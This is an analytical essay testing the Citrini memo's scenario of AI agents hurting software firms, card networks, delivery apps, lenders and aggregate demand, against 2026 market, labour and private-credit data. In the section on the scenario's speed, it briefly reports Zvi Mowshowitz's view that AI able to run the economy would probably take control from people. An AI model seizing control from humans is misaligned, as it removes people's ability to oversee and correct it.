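Workday's customers have committed only about 3% more than a year ago for the period beyond the next 12 months. Seat compression could explain this, but so could customers wanting shorter contracts while prices and products are changing so fast. The timing of a few large renewals could matter too. Benioff told analysts that Salesforce had lengthened its contracts "across all segments". Longer contracts should have made the last column grow faster than the middle one, but at Salesforce it grew far more slowly.

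ServiceNow looks strongest in the table, even though Citrini made it the main victim and investors sold it most heavily in October. Some of its growth came from acquisitions during the period, which included the cybersecurity companies Armis and Veza.

In February, the investment bank Jefferies downgraded Workday, Docusign, Monday.com and Freshworks but kept Salesforce, Intuit and Atlassian among its preferred software companies. Monday.com sells software for planning projects, and Freshworks sells customer-service software, mostly to smaller companies. Intuit makes tax and accounting software, and Atlassian's products help teams of programmers track their work.

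Pricing can't explain this division, because Salesforce and Atlassian also charge by the seat. Keeping core records doesn't always put a company on the safe side either, since Workday holds its clients' staff and pay records. Jefferies was also worried about executives leaving Workday. Results since then only weakly support the bank's view. Salesforce's contracts have grown slightly faster than Workday's, but its revenue, excluding Informatica, has grown more slowly.

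### IBM and a different way to lose

IBM's shares fell 13.1% on the day of Anthropic's COBOL post. 24/7 Wall St.'s *IBM beats Q3 2026 estimates as Software drives revenue to $17.1 billion* (2026) reports that mainframe revenue fell 20% in the third quarter, which might seem to show that customers were already leaving IBM's mainframes.

But mainframe sales always jump when IBM releases a new model and then fall back, and it had released one in 2025. *IBM三季度软件收入增长8%撑起业绩，AI咨询占比提升* (鲍, 2026) attributes the fall to this cycle. It would take several years of sales figures, including those for the next model, to show whether AI is helping customers leave.

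The rest of the company did better. IBM (2026) credited software and infrastructure for faster growth. Total revenue rose 5% to $17.1 billion. Software revenue rose 8% to $7.8 billion, though IBM has also been buying software companies.

Consulting is more worrying for IBM. The division's revenue was flat at $5.3 billion even though AI-related work had grown to about 30% of it, so other consulting must be shrinking. IBM may be replacing old projects with AI projects for the same clients, or relabelling ordinary projects as AI. Either way, AI is not bringing much extra revenue into the division.

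A software company can lose sales to AI even when AI can't do what its product does, because customers pay for both from one technology budget. The Citrini note doesn't discuss this risk, but it hurt IBM. On 14 July 2026 IBM's shares fell 25%, their largest one-day drop in more than a century, after it warned of weak second-quarter results. Its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, admitted that IBM had mishandled a shift in customers' spending from software to data-centre equipment. By October, some of the deals that customers had postponed were coming back.

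### Shopping agents and delivery apps

In the Citrini memo, shopping agents spread in early 2027, after the Chinese AI developer Qwen releases a free one and every large AI company copies it. Real products arrived sooner. OpenAI launched Dots in September 2026 for customers on its more expensive plans, and on 2 December opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month. According to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (December 2026), a Dot can browse the web, send emails and buy things through any account its user connects, without waiting to be asked. Its main competitor is Meta's agent, Muse.

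CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (October 2026) quotes Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, as saying more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts within a month and a half. That is fast, but it is less than 3% of the two countries' population, and people who set up an account don't necessarily let the agent shop for them.

An agent that works through its user's existing accounts does limited harm to the companies that provide those accounts. If someone connects a DoorDash account and asks for dinner, DoorDash still gets the order and its fees. DoorDash loses the advantage of being on the user's home screen only if the agent compares several apps and switches between them.

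The cheap new delivery apps in the memo would also struggle to make money. They give drivers 90–95% of the delivery fee, which leaves the app 25 to 50 cents on a $5 fee. If the customer pays for a $30 order by card, interchange at the memo's 2–3% costs 60 to 90 cents, so the app loses money even before the cost of refunds and complaints. It would need to charge restaurants a commission too, as the existing apps do, or persuade customers to pay without a card.

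A new app also needs drivers near the restaurant when someone orders. An app with few orders attracts few drivers, so its deliveries are slow. The agents in the memo look for the fastest delivery as well as the lowest fee, so they would often still choose DoorDash. Citrini answers that drivers will use a single screen showing jobs from twenty or thirty apps at once. That would help new apps find drivers, but a driver who takes jobs from several apps at once may deliver cold food for all of them.

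A more realistic danger is that agents will make DoorDash and Uber Eats compete harder with each other. Both already have drivers and restaurants in most American cities, so this doesn't require a new competitor. Many customers now open the same app every time and never see the other's price. If agents check both for every order, each app will have to charge less or deliver faster to win it. The ads that restaurants buy inside the apps would also work poorly on agents. Both effects would reduce the apps' profits without taking away many orders.

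### Why shoppers may keep using cards

To avoid interchange, an agent has to find a shop that accepts another kind of payment, such as stablecoins. It then sends the stablecoins directly from the shopper's digital wallet to the shop's, and no bank collects a percentage.

The shop pays interchange, so an agent saves its user nothing by avoiding the card unless the shop charges less for other ways of paying. That discount has to be large enough to replace what the shopper gives up by not using the card.

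On a $100 card purchase, for example, the shop's side might pay $2.50 in interchange. Many credit cards give their holders about 2% back, or $2 here, and card issuers pay for those rewards largely out of interchange. If the shopper paid without the card, the shop could afford a discount of up to $2.50, but the shopper would need at least $2 to replace the lost rewards. That leaves a gain of only 50 cents for them to divide. The card also lets the shopper pay about a month later, which is worth about 33 cents at a 4% savings rate and reduces the gain to 17 cents.

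A shopper who paid with a stablecoin instead of a card would also lose the card's protection. American law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50, and the card issuer can take money back from a shop that never sends the goods. A stablecoin transfer is normally final. Protection matters more when software does the buying, because the user may not notice a fake shop until the parcel fails to arrive. But a cardholder may have little claim if the agent had permission to buy and chose badly.

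People who borrow on their cards have a stronger reason to keep using them. An agent can't pay in stablecoins that its user doesn't have, so someone would have to lend the user the money. A new lender could do that, but it would need to charge for the risk, as card issuers do now.

Cards look much more vulnerable when the shopper gets no rewards, because the shop and the shopper could then share almost the whole $2.50. They are probably also vulnerable in payments between two pieces of software, since an agent that buys data from another agent has no use for air miles. Many such payments may be for less than a dollar, and card processors usually add a fixed fee of several cents to each transaction. Citrini also expected agents to save most on fees when they trade with each other. Its argument is therefore fairly good for trade between agents but much weaker for a family's weekly shopping.

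Agents can also reduce card fees while still paying by card. If an agent finds the same goods for $90 instead of $100, interchange at 2.5% falls from $2.50 to $2.25. In the memo, Mastercard's managers cite this kind of price comparison as one cause of the company's slowdown.

Mastercard and Visa could adapt more easily than the banks that issue their cards, because they earn fees for running the networks and could also charge for moving stablecoins. In the memo, Visa's shares recover partly because analysts think it is well prepared to do this. American Express issues most of its own cards, so it would lose interchange directly.

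Citrini's memo includes invented Mastercard results dated 29 April 2027. Mastercard's real report for the first quarter of 2027 will be the first direct test of this part of the memo. If it shows a slowdown in purchases, investors would still need evidence that agents were paying some other way, because purchases also slow when shoppers are short of money.

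## Could AI raise output and still shrink the economy people live in?

AI could increase what the economy is able to produce and still cause a recession. That would happen only if much of the gain went to people who neither spent nor invested it, and the government and the central bank didn't make up for the shortfall in demand. The United States wasn't in that position in late 2026, when the economy was growing fast and consumers were still spending. There is better evidence that companies more exposed to AI agents advertise fewer junior jobs, which is a smaller worry.

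The Citrini note describes an economic loop in which companies replace staff with AI, the lost pay reduces sales, and weaker sales push companies to replace more staff. The economist Noah Smith points out in Noahpinion's *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story* that the note has no explicit model of the economy, so readers can't see which assumptions cause the crash. Most of them can be worked out from the note's figures with some arithmetic.

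### Can output be nobody's income?

Economists can measure GDP by adding up either spending on newly made goods and services or the wages, profits and other income earned from making them. The two totals match, apart from measurement errors, because whatever a buyer pays becomes someone's income. So "ghost GDP" can't exist if it means output that is nobody's income.

Pierre Yared, acting chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, told Bloomberg the day after the market fell that the note "violates some of the basic accounting in economics", according to PYMNTS's *White House Economist Rejects AI Doomsday Fears* (2026). In his view, AI will either raise production, income and spending together or fail to deliver on its promise. Gerard MacDonell, one of the critics in Cingari (2026), *Economists Challenge Citrini's AI Doom Thesis, Call It 'Allegorical'*, appealed to Say's law, the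 principle that producing something gives somebody the income to buy something else.

Other critics apply the same reasoning to the companies in the note. The journalist Josh Barro argues that if DoorDash's profit margins disappear, diners, drivers and restaurant owners must be sharing the savings, and they can spend them. Albrecht, in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, finds some of Citrini's company stories plausible but objects to concluding from them that the whole economy would suffer, because one company's lost revenue is another's saving.

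All this is correct, but it doesn't rule out a slump. The accounts record what companies sold, which may be much less than they could make, and they balance even in a depression. If people try to save more than companies want to invest, shops sell less, companies cut production, and incomes fall until saving and investment match again. Yared's two outcomes leave out a third, in which AI works but companies can't find enough customers for what it lets them make. Barro also notes that labour's share of GDP falls sharply in the memo, so Citrini's real claim is about who receives the income.

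Frank Flight of Citadel Securities made the accounting objection more carefully in *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026). He argues that if measured output rises, then consumption, investment, government spending or net exports must rise too. Most of the Citrini memo is consistent with this, because its economy is in recession by the second quarter of 2027, with output and spending both falling.

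The memo's boom is harder to defend. In the memo, GDP grows strongly during 2026 while the consumer economy, 70% of GDP, shrinks. Flight puts AI investment at about $650 billion a year, or 2% of GDP. In the memo, the biggest AI companies spend $150–200 billion a quarter on data centres, or at most $800 billion a year. The extra $150 billion would offset a fall of less than 1% in consumer spending, so GDP would soon stop growing unless exports, government spending or other investment grew a great deal.

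### Who spends the savings?

Citrini's imaginary company cuts its payroll from $100 million to $70 million and raises its AI spending from $5 million to $20 million. Its staff lose $30 million and its AI suppliers gain $15 million. The company saves the remaining $15 million, which goes to its owners as profit or to its customers as lower prices.

Suppose the staff cut their spending by 80% of the pay they lose, or $24 million, and cover the rest from their savings. The AI suppliers spend all of their extra $15 million on chips, buildings, electricity and salaries. Total spending then falls by $9 million. It recovers if the people who receive the $15 million cost saving spend at least $9 million of it, or 60%.

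The general rule for this example is

x = 2w − s,

where x is the share of the saving that somebody must spend to keep demand level, w is the share of lost pay that workers stop spending, and s is the share of their extra revenue that AI suppliers spend. The 2 is there because the workers lose twice as much as the suppliers gain.

| Workers cut spending by | AI suppliers spend | Owners or customers must spend at least |
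|---|---|---|
| 80% of lost pay | 100% of extra revenue | 60% of the saving |
| 60% | 100% | 20% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 80% | 50% | 110% |

Workers might cut their spending by only 60% if they received generous unemployment benefits or expected to find similar work soon. The last row could describe the United States if half of the suppliers' extra revenue paid for chips made in Taiwan. That money would still be income, but mostly for people who live and shop in Taiwan. The owners and customers would then have to spend more than they had gained, by borrowing or using savings. In the memo, Taiwan and South Korea do very well.

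Whether the company keeps the saving or cuts its prices also matters a great deal. Ordinary customers would probably spend well over 60% of what they saved. Wealthy shareholders would probably spend less on themselves, but a company that uses its profits to build a factory creates as much demand as one whose shareholders buy cars. Flight accepts that people spend less of an extra dollar of profit than of an extra dollar of wages, but he argues that they still spend some of it, and that a lasting slump also requires investment opportunities to run out.

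The economist Marco Annunziata compared the note to *The War of the Worlds* and thought investors' real worry was still that spending on AI wouldn't pay off quickly enough. But a collapse in AI investment would make Citrini's problem worse if companies had already laid off staff. When the suppliers stopped building data centres, s would drop, and the owners and customers would have to spend more to fill the gap.

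### Does the loop have a brake?

If the owners keep the $15 million saving and spend or invest only 30% of it, spending falls short by $4.5 million. Other people lose that income and cut their own spending by 80% of it, or $3.6 million, and so on. Each loss is smaller than the last, so the fall slows by itself, and the losses add up to $22.5 million. Taxes and imports would make the real total smaller, since part of each lost dollar would have gone to the government or abroad anyway.

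The loop has "no natural brake", as Citrini puts it, only if companies keep finding more staff to replace. The company in the example has $70 million of pay left, so it can cut another $30 million only twice. It would also probably have automated the easiest jobs first.

Flight suggests another limit on replacing workers with AI. AI needs chips, data centres and electricity, so if companies all want more of it at once, its price should rise until people are cheaper for some tasks. In the example, the price of AI would have to double. The company would then pay $110 million whether it kept its old staff and level of AI use or replaced workers as the note describes.

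A shortage of computing power could slow companies down for a while, but AI's price could also keep falling. In his interview about the note, van Geelen mentioned MiniMax, a Chinese model that costs 90% less than Anthropic's, according to StationLM. If the company's AI bill also fell by 90%, from $20 million to $2 million, it would save $33 million instead of $15 million, but its AI suppliers would receive $3 million less than they did before the layoffs. The owners or customers would then have to spend 82% of the saving to keep demand from falling.

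The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz treats cheap AI as a reason for optimism in *Citrini's Scenario Is a Great but Deeply Flawed Thought*. He argues that AI that does $100 of labour for $70 will soon do it for $7, then for 70 cents, and that competition will force companies to pass the savings on to customers. But if a few companies can keep their prices up while their costs fall, cheap AI makes the shortfall in spending larger.

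Mowshowitz reports that Alap Shah, the note's co-author, expects AI companies to take a cut when their agents shop for people, which would send more of the money to those companies' owners. Mowshowitz replies that an agent able to find the cheapest delivery can also find a cheaper agent, so the commission wouldn't last long. His reply is strong if people can easily move their records and preferences between agents, but people who have connected their bank, email and shopping accounts to one agent may not bother to switch.

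### Falling prices and fixed debts

Mowshowitz also argues that prices would fall along with wages. He guesses that if unemployment rose to 10% in two years, wages would drop by 10–20%, but people might still be able to buy more than before. The memo largely overlooks falling prices. In its scenario, people lose income but get little benefit from the cheap services that AI provides.

People who owe money would still be in trouble, because their debts don't fall with prices. A household that earns $10,000 a month after tax and pays $3,000 on its mortgage has $7,000 left. If its income and all prices drop by 20%, it earns $8,000 and has $5,000 left, which buys what $6,250 used to buy. The household can buy 11% less after its mortgage payment, even though its pay fell no more than prices did. Someone who rents, or has paid off their mortgage, could be fine.

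The economist Tyler Cowen gives a different reason for optimism in *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (Marginal Revolution, 2026). He argues that if AI improves very quickly, people will want to spend their money on amazing new products instead of holding on to it. This is a good answer to the fear that rich people will run out of things they want. But it doesn't help someone who has just lost a salary, because wanting a new product doesn't give them the money to buy it.

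Flight also notes that John Maynard Keynes predicted in 1930 that rising productivity would shorten the working week to 15 hours within about a century. Productivity did rise, but people chose to consume far more instead of working far less. Citrini replies that AI might also do the work of making whatever people want next, in which case extra demand would raise profits without creating many jobs.

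### Could the government fill the gap?

The government could keep consumer spending up by giving people money. In the example where the owners spend only 30% of the saving, the gap is $4.5 million. The government could close it by borrowing $5.6 million and giving it to the laid-off staff, who spend 80% of it. If it taxed the owners instead, it would need $9 million, or 60% of their gain, because the tax would also reduce the owners' spending.

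Mowshowitz thinks the government could print the money. During the pandemic it paid people while production was falling, so prices rose. In Citrini's scenario, AI lets companies produce more than they can sell, so extra money would cause less inflation. He adds that if the economy grew as fast as the scenario implies, the country could grow out of its debts.

In the memo, politicians are still arguing over such payments while tax revenue falls. Two commenters on Mowshowitz's essay thought AI profits would be harder to tax than wages, since companies can move profits to tax havens. That is a good objection to a permanent programme funded by taxes on AI companies, but it matters less in an emergency, when the government can borrow first.

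According to Mowshowitz, Cowen believes ordinary monetary policy would be enough. Mowshowitz doubts it, and Mian, Straub and Sufi give a reason for caution in *Indebted Demand*. They observe that savers put aside more of a lasting rise in income than borrowers do. When savers gain and lend, borrowers can keep spending for a while, but they must then use part of their income to pay off their debts. Lower interest rates encourage more of this borrowing, which supports spending now but weakens demand later.

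The political objection to the note therefore depends on how quickly a government would act. Flight expects democracies to respond to mass displacement, and governments did so within weeks when the pandemic began. But those governments knew the crisis had started, whereas in the memo people's savings hide the damage at first.

Citrini is also right that cheap loans can't make a product manager worth $180,000 a year again if an AI agent costs $200 a month. Government payments could keep shops and restaurants busy without bringing back the jobs. Many people could be left with less money, lower status and no obvious way to recover either, even if the country avoided a recession.

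### The slow version

People can lose out from new technology for a long time without a crash. In Britain in the late 18th and early 19th centuries, output per person grew while wages stagnated. The economist Robert Allen named this the Engels' pause, after Friedrich Engels, who described it at the time. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the technology analyst Paul Kedrosky raised it with the Financial Times columnist Robert Armstrong as a more realistic version of the worry in the note. Allen told Armstrong that Britain and America have been in another such pause since the early 1970s.

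*Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*, published in January 2026 by Yared's Council of Economic Advisers, uses the Industrial Revolution as a model and describes how industrialising countries pulled ahead of the rest of the world. The comparison is awkward for optimists because workers in Britain, the first country to industrialise, waited decades for much of the benefit.

The Engels' pause also counts against Citrini's argument, because output kept growing throughout it. By the note's own figures, labour's share of US GDP fell from 64% in 1974 to 56% in 2024, yet Americans kept spending. If workers would have spent 80% of that lost share and owners spend or invest 30% of it, the shift reduced demand by 4% of GDP over 50 years, or less than 0.1% a year. Lower interest rates, borrowing or a little extra government spending could easily make up for that.

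In the memo, labour's share falls another ten points in four years. On the same assumptions, this would reduce demand by 5% of national income, or about 1.25% a year, which could cause a recession if nobody responded. Spread over fifteen years, the longest timescale van Geelen later suggested, the loss would be about 0.3% a year. This longer timescale weakens the case for a crash more than most of his critics' arguments do, though labour's share would still fall by the same amount.

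Mowshowitz objects to the speed for a different reason. In the memo, AI is smarter than nearly all humans and runs much of the economy by 2028. He thinks such systems would probably take control from people, which would make a recession a minor concern. Citrini's scenario requires AI that can replace most office workers within about two years but can't change anything more important than their jobs.

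### The US economy in 2026

The economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, according to Axios' *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (November 2026). The government had raised its first estimate because of consumer spending and of business investment driven by the AI build-out. Growth like this rules out a recession in 2026, but the memo's scenario doesn't include one that year either, and the economy in it looks excellent until the autumn.

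Productivity is a better test of the memo's scenario, in which output per hour grows faster than at any time since the 1950s. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that productivity was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier (*Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, November 2026), a growth rate at the low end of its range over the past two years. If AI were letting companies do the same work with far fewer people, productivity should be rising quickly. Companies may need more time to reorganise their work, but without a productivity boom, the economy can't yet have the memo's problem of producing more than people can afford.

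International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (December 2026) reports that employees' pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income (GDP measured by income) in the same quarter. At that rate, 2026 will be the first year since records began in 1929 that their share is below half.

The 49.6% figure isn't comparable with the 56% and 46% in the note because it includes only what employers pay their employees. Broader measures also count part of what self-employed people earn, so they give higher figures, and Citrini probably used one of these for its 56%. Comparing the 49.6% with that 56% would make it look as if labour's share had dropped by more than six points since 2024, nearly two-thirds of the fall in the note. The record low does fit Citrini's story that owners are gaining on workers. But the share was falling long before AI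 agents existed, and one record low doesn't show that AI has made it fall faster.

Unemployment was 4.28% when Flight wrote his reply in February, and job adverts for software engineers were up 11% from a year earlier. Both figures were good evidence that AI hadn't yet caused mass layoffs, but much weaker evidence about the rest of 2026, because companies were only beginning to use agents heavily.

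In the memo's scenario, job openings fall below 5.5 million in October 2026, down 15% from a year earlier, with about 1.7 unemployed people for each opening. That implies roughly 9.4 million unemployed people, or about 5.5% of the labour force. Most of the rise in unemployment to 10.2% comes later, so an ordinary rate at the end of 2026 wouldn't prove Citrini wrong.

### How quickly are companies using agents?

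Flight argued that new technologies spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the remaining users have less to gain. He also cited a survey in which the share of Americans using AI every day at work was "unexpectedly stable". He reasoned that daily use should have been rising sharply if AI were about to replace many workers.

The survey may have measured the wrong thing. It asked people how often they used AI, but an agent can do hundreds of tasks for someone without changing their answer. In *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026) used records from OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to hundreds of AI models. They counted tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models read and write.

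| Month | Tokens processed by OpenRouter (trillions) | Share from agents |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 21 | 8.5% |
| February 2026 | 48 | 44.8% |
| September 2026 | 483 | 76.8% |

Total use on OpenRouter rose about 23-fold in a year, and use by agents rose about 200-fold. OpenRouter handles only about 2% of the world's AI use, and some of its growth may have come from customers switching from other services. Agents also use far more tokens per request than chatbots do, so useful work grew less than token use did. Even so, this growth looks like the middle of an S-curve, and Flight's evidence that adoption was slow was out of date by the summer.

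### Companies exposed to agents advertise fewer jobs

Borri and colleagues then looked for an effect on hiring. For each company listed on the US stock market, they estimated

weekly share return = α + β × growth in agent use + γ × market return + error.

β measures how a company's shares move in weeks when agent use grows unusually fast, after allowing for the market as a whole. The researchers calculated it over 26 weeks at a time and compared it with each company's later job adverts. They matched 34.8 million adverts to 1,784 companies.

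A high β means that a company's shares tended to do well when agent use grew. A company with a β one standard deviation above the average (higher than roughly five-sixths of companies) increased its job adverts by 2.1% less over the next six months and 3.2% less over nine. Investors expected these companies to gain from agents, so their weaker hiring probably isn't a sign that agents were taking their customers.

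The researchers also used the release of Claude Code 2.0, a much better coding agent, on 29 September 2025. They fixed each company's β just before the release, so the share-price falls of early 2026 couldn't affect it. Until then, growth in job adverts had not differed significantly between companies with high and low β. Afterwards, adverts grew 4.7% less over six months for each additional standard deviation of β.

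This is the best evidence so far that agents reduce hiring, though it has weaknesses. Few investors watch OpenRouter's weekly traffic, so β might reflect some other news that affects both share prices and AI use. The researchers checked this and found that high-β companies were later more likely to mention AI agents in official filings, but only by 1.4 percentage points. The study also compares companies with one another, so total employment might not have changed if people who couldn't get a job at one company found one elsewhere.

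Two of the results don't fit the spiral in the memo, where the damage grows every quarter and real wages drop for most of 2026. The gap in job adverts was 4.3% after nine months, slightly smaller than after six, although companies were using agents much more by then. Advertised wages also didn't fall.

Borri and colleagues summarise other research with broadly similar findings. Hampole and colleagues found that AI reduces demand for the tasks it can do, but that workers moving to other tasks and growth at companies that adopt AI offset much of the loss. Using payroll records, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found weaker employment growth among young people in jobs exposed to AI, mainly because companies hired fewer of them.

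An earlier version of that last finding caused a long argument. Derek Thompson writes that a Stanford team reported in August 2025 that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs had fallen 13% since ChatGPT appeared. The journalist Josh Tyrangiel then interviewed many economists, most of whom wanted to find flaws in the study, and he concluded that no data showed that AI had affected jobs. The new study of job adverts makes that conclusion harder to defend.

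### The wrong people for a crash

Borri and colleagues found that the fall in adverts was concentrated in junior jobs. Over the six months after the release of Claude Code 2.0, adverts for non-senior positions grew 4.5% less for each standard deviation of β. They found no statistically significant effect for senior positions or for jobs requiring at least six years of experience. Adverts in which employers expected applicants to use AI tools hardly changed.

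Jason Furman, who ran the Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, estimates in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (2026) that about ten people with today's AI could do most of what the council's 35 staff did when he was in charge. He also warns of serious difficulties in "certain pockets of the labor market". But he distinguishes repeating the council's old work from deciding what it should do next. With AI, a staff of 35 might write much better reports than the council did then. Whether agents replace workers or make them more productive will depend largely on whether employers choose smaller staffs or better work.

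The concentration in junior jobs matters for Citrini's argument because the crash it describes starts with high earners. In the memo, the top 10% of earners account for more than half of all consumer spending, and they lose their jobs or take large pay cuts. A graduate who can't find a first job is harmed, but she has no large salary to lose, probably has no mortgage, and isn't counted in layoff figures. If companies stopped hiring graduates for years, they would eventually run short of experienced staff, unless AI could do the senior jobs by then.

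## Did the fear reach lenders and India's IT companies?

The fear that AI would ruin software companies reached their lenders before Citrini published its note. In late 2025, investors began asking private-credit funds to return more of their money. These requests rose further in early 2026 and had started to ease by December. Far fewer software borrowers than software shares got into serious trouble, and the trouble at Medallia, the best-known case, began in mid-2025. India's IT companies face a more direct threat than the lenders because they sell programmers' time, which coding agents save.

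### How lost subscriptions become a bad loan

Unlike a factory owner, a software company owns little that a lender could seize and sell if a loan fails, so private lenders rely on the money the company brings in. *Financing the digital economy* (Doerr, 2026) describes this as lending against cash flows and intangible assets, such as program code and customer contracts.

In this invented example, a private equity firm buys a software company for $700 million. It puts in $400 million from its own investors and borrows the other $300 million at 10% interest. The software company's sales later fall by 15%.

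| $ million | At the purchase | After sales fall 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly subscription revenue | 100 | 85 |
| Yearly costs | 65 | 65 |
| Left to pay interest | 35 | 20 |
| Interest due | 30 | 30 |
| What a buyer would pay for the company | 700 (7 times revenue) | 255 (3 times revenue) |
| Value of the owner's stake | 400 | 0 |
| Value of the loan | 300 | 255 |

The costs stay the same because they are mostly the salaries of people who maintain the program, which needs maintaining however many customers it has. A 15% fall in sales therefore cuts the money available for interest by 43%. Buyers of the company also pay less for each dollar of revenue once they doubt that it will grow. The owner loses everything before the lender loses anything, so a fall in software shares is a poor guide to losses on software loans.

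Instead of declaring a default, the lender can accept $20 million in cash and add the missing $10 million to the debt, an arrangement called payment in kind. The company owes $31 million in interest the following year. Avalos and colleagues warn that such arrangements can delay when outsiders notice the strain.

The loan to Zendesk, the borrower that defaults in the Citrini note, was more aggressive than this one. Bloomberg Law's *Private Lenders Set Yield on $5 Billion Zendesk Loans at 8.5%* (2022) reports that Zendesk borrowed $3.75 billion at the start, so it owed about $319 million a year in interest. Citrini Research puts the whole $5 billion of debt at roughly 25 times yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation, which implies earnings of about $200 million. If that is right, Zendesk's earnings didn't cover its interest when it borrowed, and the lenders were counting on growth.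 The interest rate also floats, so each percentage-point rise in the benchmark rate costs Zendesk another $37.5 million a year.

The rest of the $5 billion was credit that Zendesk could draw later, as Gulf Times reported at the time. Citrini's figure of a $2.1 billion loss assumes that Zendesk draws all of it. At 58 cents on the dollar, lenders would lose about $1.6 billion on the original loan alone. The memo places the default in September 2027, so it's too early to check. KSL's *Private credit roundup*, a Reuters report from October 2026 on strains in the industry, doesn't mention Zendesk, which is weak evidence that the company was still paying.

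### Can investors take their money out?

In Citrini's memo, lenders say reassuringly that they have "permanent capital", money that investors can't demand back, but the danger comes from the life insurers they own. Whether investors can withdraw their money depends on the kind of fund. Some of the largest are business development companies (BDCs), US funds that lend to small and mid-sized private companies.

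| Who provides the money | How they get it back | What this does to the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Pension funds and other institutions that commit for years | They wait, for seven to ten years in the memo | Nothing until the fund ends |
| Shareholders in a listed BDC | They sell their shares to someone else | The share price falls, but the fund keeps its cash |
| Investors in a non-traded BDC | They ask the fund for cash each quarter | The fund must find the cash, usually up to a limit of 5% |
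| Life insurance policyholders | They cash in the policy, often for a fee | The insurer must find the cash |

INSEAD Knowledge's *When patient capital meets impatient investors* explains that institutions in the first row took over much of this lending after 2008, when new rules made it expensive for banks. Citrini's description is fair for these institutions. But the memo omits non-traded BDCs, which many individual investors use and where the pressure first appeared in 2026. Such funds hold about a quarter of BDCs' software loans, according to Avalos and colleagues.

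In April, shares in some listed BDCs were trading about 20% below the stated value of the funds' assets after debts, according to The Star's *Private credit stress raises systemic fears* (2026). If a fund has borrowed one dollar for every dollar of its shareholders' money, a 20% discount means that buyers value its loans about 10% below the fund's own figure. Investors were worried about falling returns and competition among lenders as well as AI.

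### Two studies that seem to disagree

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, published two studies of software lending in 2026. The March study, *Private credit's software lending meets AI disruption* (2026), estimates that private-credit funds had lent over $500 billion to SaaS companies by the end of 2025, up from almost $8 billion in 2015. The 2025 total was 19% of all their direct loans. The July bulletin by Avalos and colleagues gives a lower figure of about $115 billion because it covers only BDCs, which make roughly a fifth of US direct loans. Software also accounts for about a fifth of BDCs' lending, so the two studies give similar estimates of how exposed lenders are.

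The two studies appear to disagree about whether investors treated software lending differently from other lending. The March study finds that BDCs with a lot of software lending had done about 5 percentage points worse since October 2025 than those with little. BDC shares fell about 10% on average between October and February, while software shares fell almost 30%. Avalos and colleagues, however, find that neither the BDCs nor their shareholders had priced software lending differently.

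The July study's loan data stop at the end of 2025, before the worst of the selling, while the March study covers share prices into February.

The studies also differ in what they measure, with the March study using changes in share prices and Avalos and colleagues using the ratio of share price to dividend. If a BDC's shares fall from $20 to $19 and it cuts its yearly dividend from $2 to $1.90, its shareholders lose 5% but the ratio stays at 10. If the dividend stayed at $2, the ratio would still fall only to 9.5. A difference that small is hard to see between two groups of 17 funds whose ratios overlap widely.

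Avalos and colleagues also sorted the BDCs by how much they had lent to software companies in 2020, so a fund that bought most of its software loans in 2021 could be in the low-exposure group. The March result is the better guide to how shareholders behaved during the scare, though some other weakness shared by the software-heavy funds could explain it.

The July study covers the lenders' behaviour much more thoroughly. It finds that by late 2025 software companies paid about the same margin over the benchmark rate as other borrowers, and that margins had been shrinking for everyone. Perhaps lenders had picked only software companies that were as safe as their other customers. Less than 1% of software loans were behind on payments, a smaller share than for the rest of the BDCs' loans. But about three-quarters of the software lending went to makers of products such as productivity and automation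 tools, which AI can replace most directly. Lenders competing for business may instead have charged too little for that risk.

Reuters (2026) examined the filings of 44 BDCs and found that their investments were worth $92.9 billion on 30 June 2026, 2.4% less than their cost of $95.2 billion. Six months earlier, they were worth 0.7% less than cost. Part of the shortfall came from wider margins across the market, which make older loans worth less, but the borrowers in difficulty were mostly software companies.

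### The queue for withdrawals

Investors withdrew 4.4% of private debt funds' net assets in the last quarter of 2025, up from 1.6% the quarter before, according to Fitch figures in PE Insights' *Software reset prompts recalibration across private equity portfolios*. In February Blue Owl stopped individual investors from cashing out of one of its funds. Edwards (2026), in *In the $3 trillion private credit market, the ‘shadow default’ rate*, described an unnerved market on the morning of 22 February, hours before the Citrini note appeared.

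Investors asked to withdraw a record $5.4 billion from two other Blue Owl funds in the first quarter. Requests fell to $4.7 billion in the second quarter and $4.2 billion in the third. The note and the fall in lenders' shares on 23 February may both have contributed to the record, but investors were already asking to withdraw money before either happened.

Early in the year, one large non-traded BDC paid out more than its withdrawal limit for the first time. Funds then became stricter, and Blackstone's flagship fund, the largest of its kind, limited withdrawals in June, according to Reuters' *Blackstone private credit fund caps withdrawals as redemption requests surge* (2026). Investors in 19 non-traded BDCs asked to withdraw $13.8 billion in the third quarter and received about 40% of it, according to *KKR’s K-FITS Met All Redemption Requests* (2026).

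These figures exaggerate how many new investors want to leave, because those who receive only part of their money usually ask again. The table's estimates of new requests assume that each fund paid out 5% the quarter before and sold no new shares, and that investors resubmitted every unfilled request. If some didn't ask again, more of the requests were new. The Blue Owl figures compare the second and third quarters, and the Blackstone figures, from 中金在线's *黑石旗下750亿美元私人信用基金赎回请求回落 新份额销售依然滞后* (2026), compare the third and fourth.

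| Fund | Requests, previous quarter | Requests, latest quarter | Estimated new requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Owl Technology Income | 38.1% of shares | 39.0% | 4.2% |
| Blue Owl Credit Income | 18.8% | 16.8% | 2.3% |
| Blackstone Private Credit Fund | About 10% | About 9% | 3.7% |

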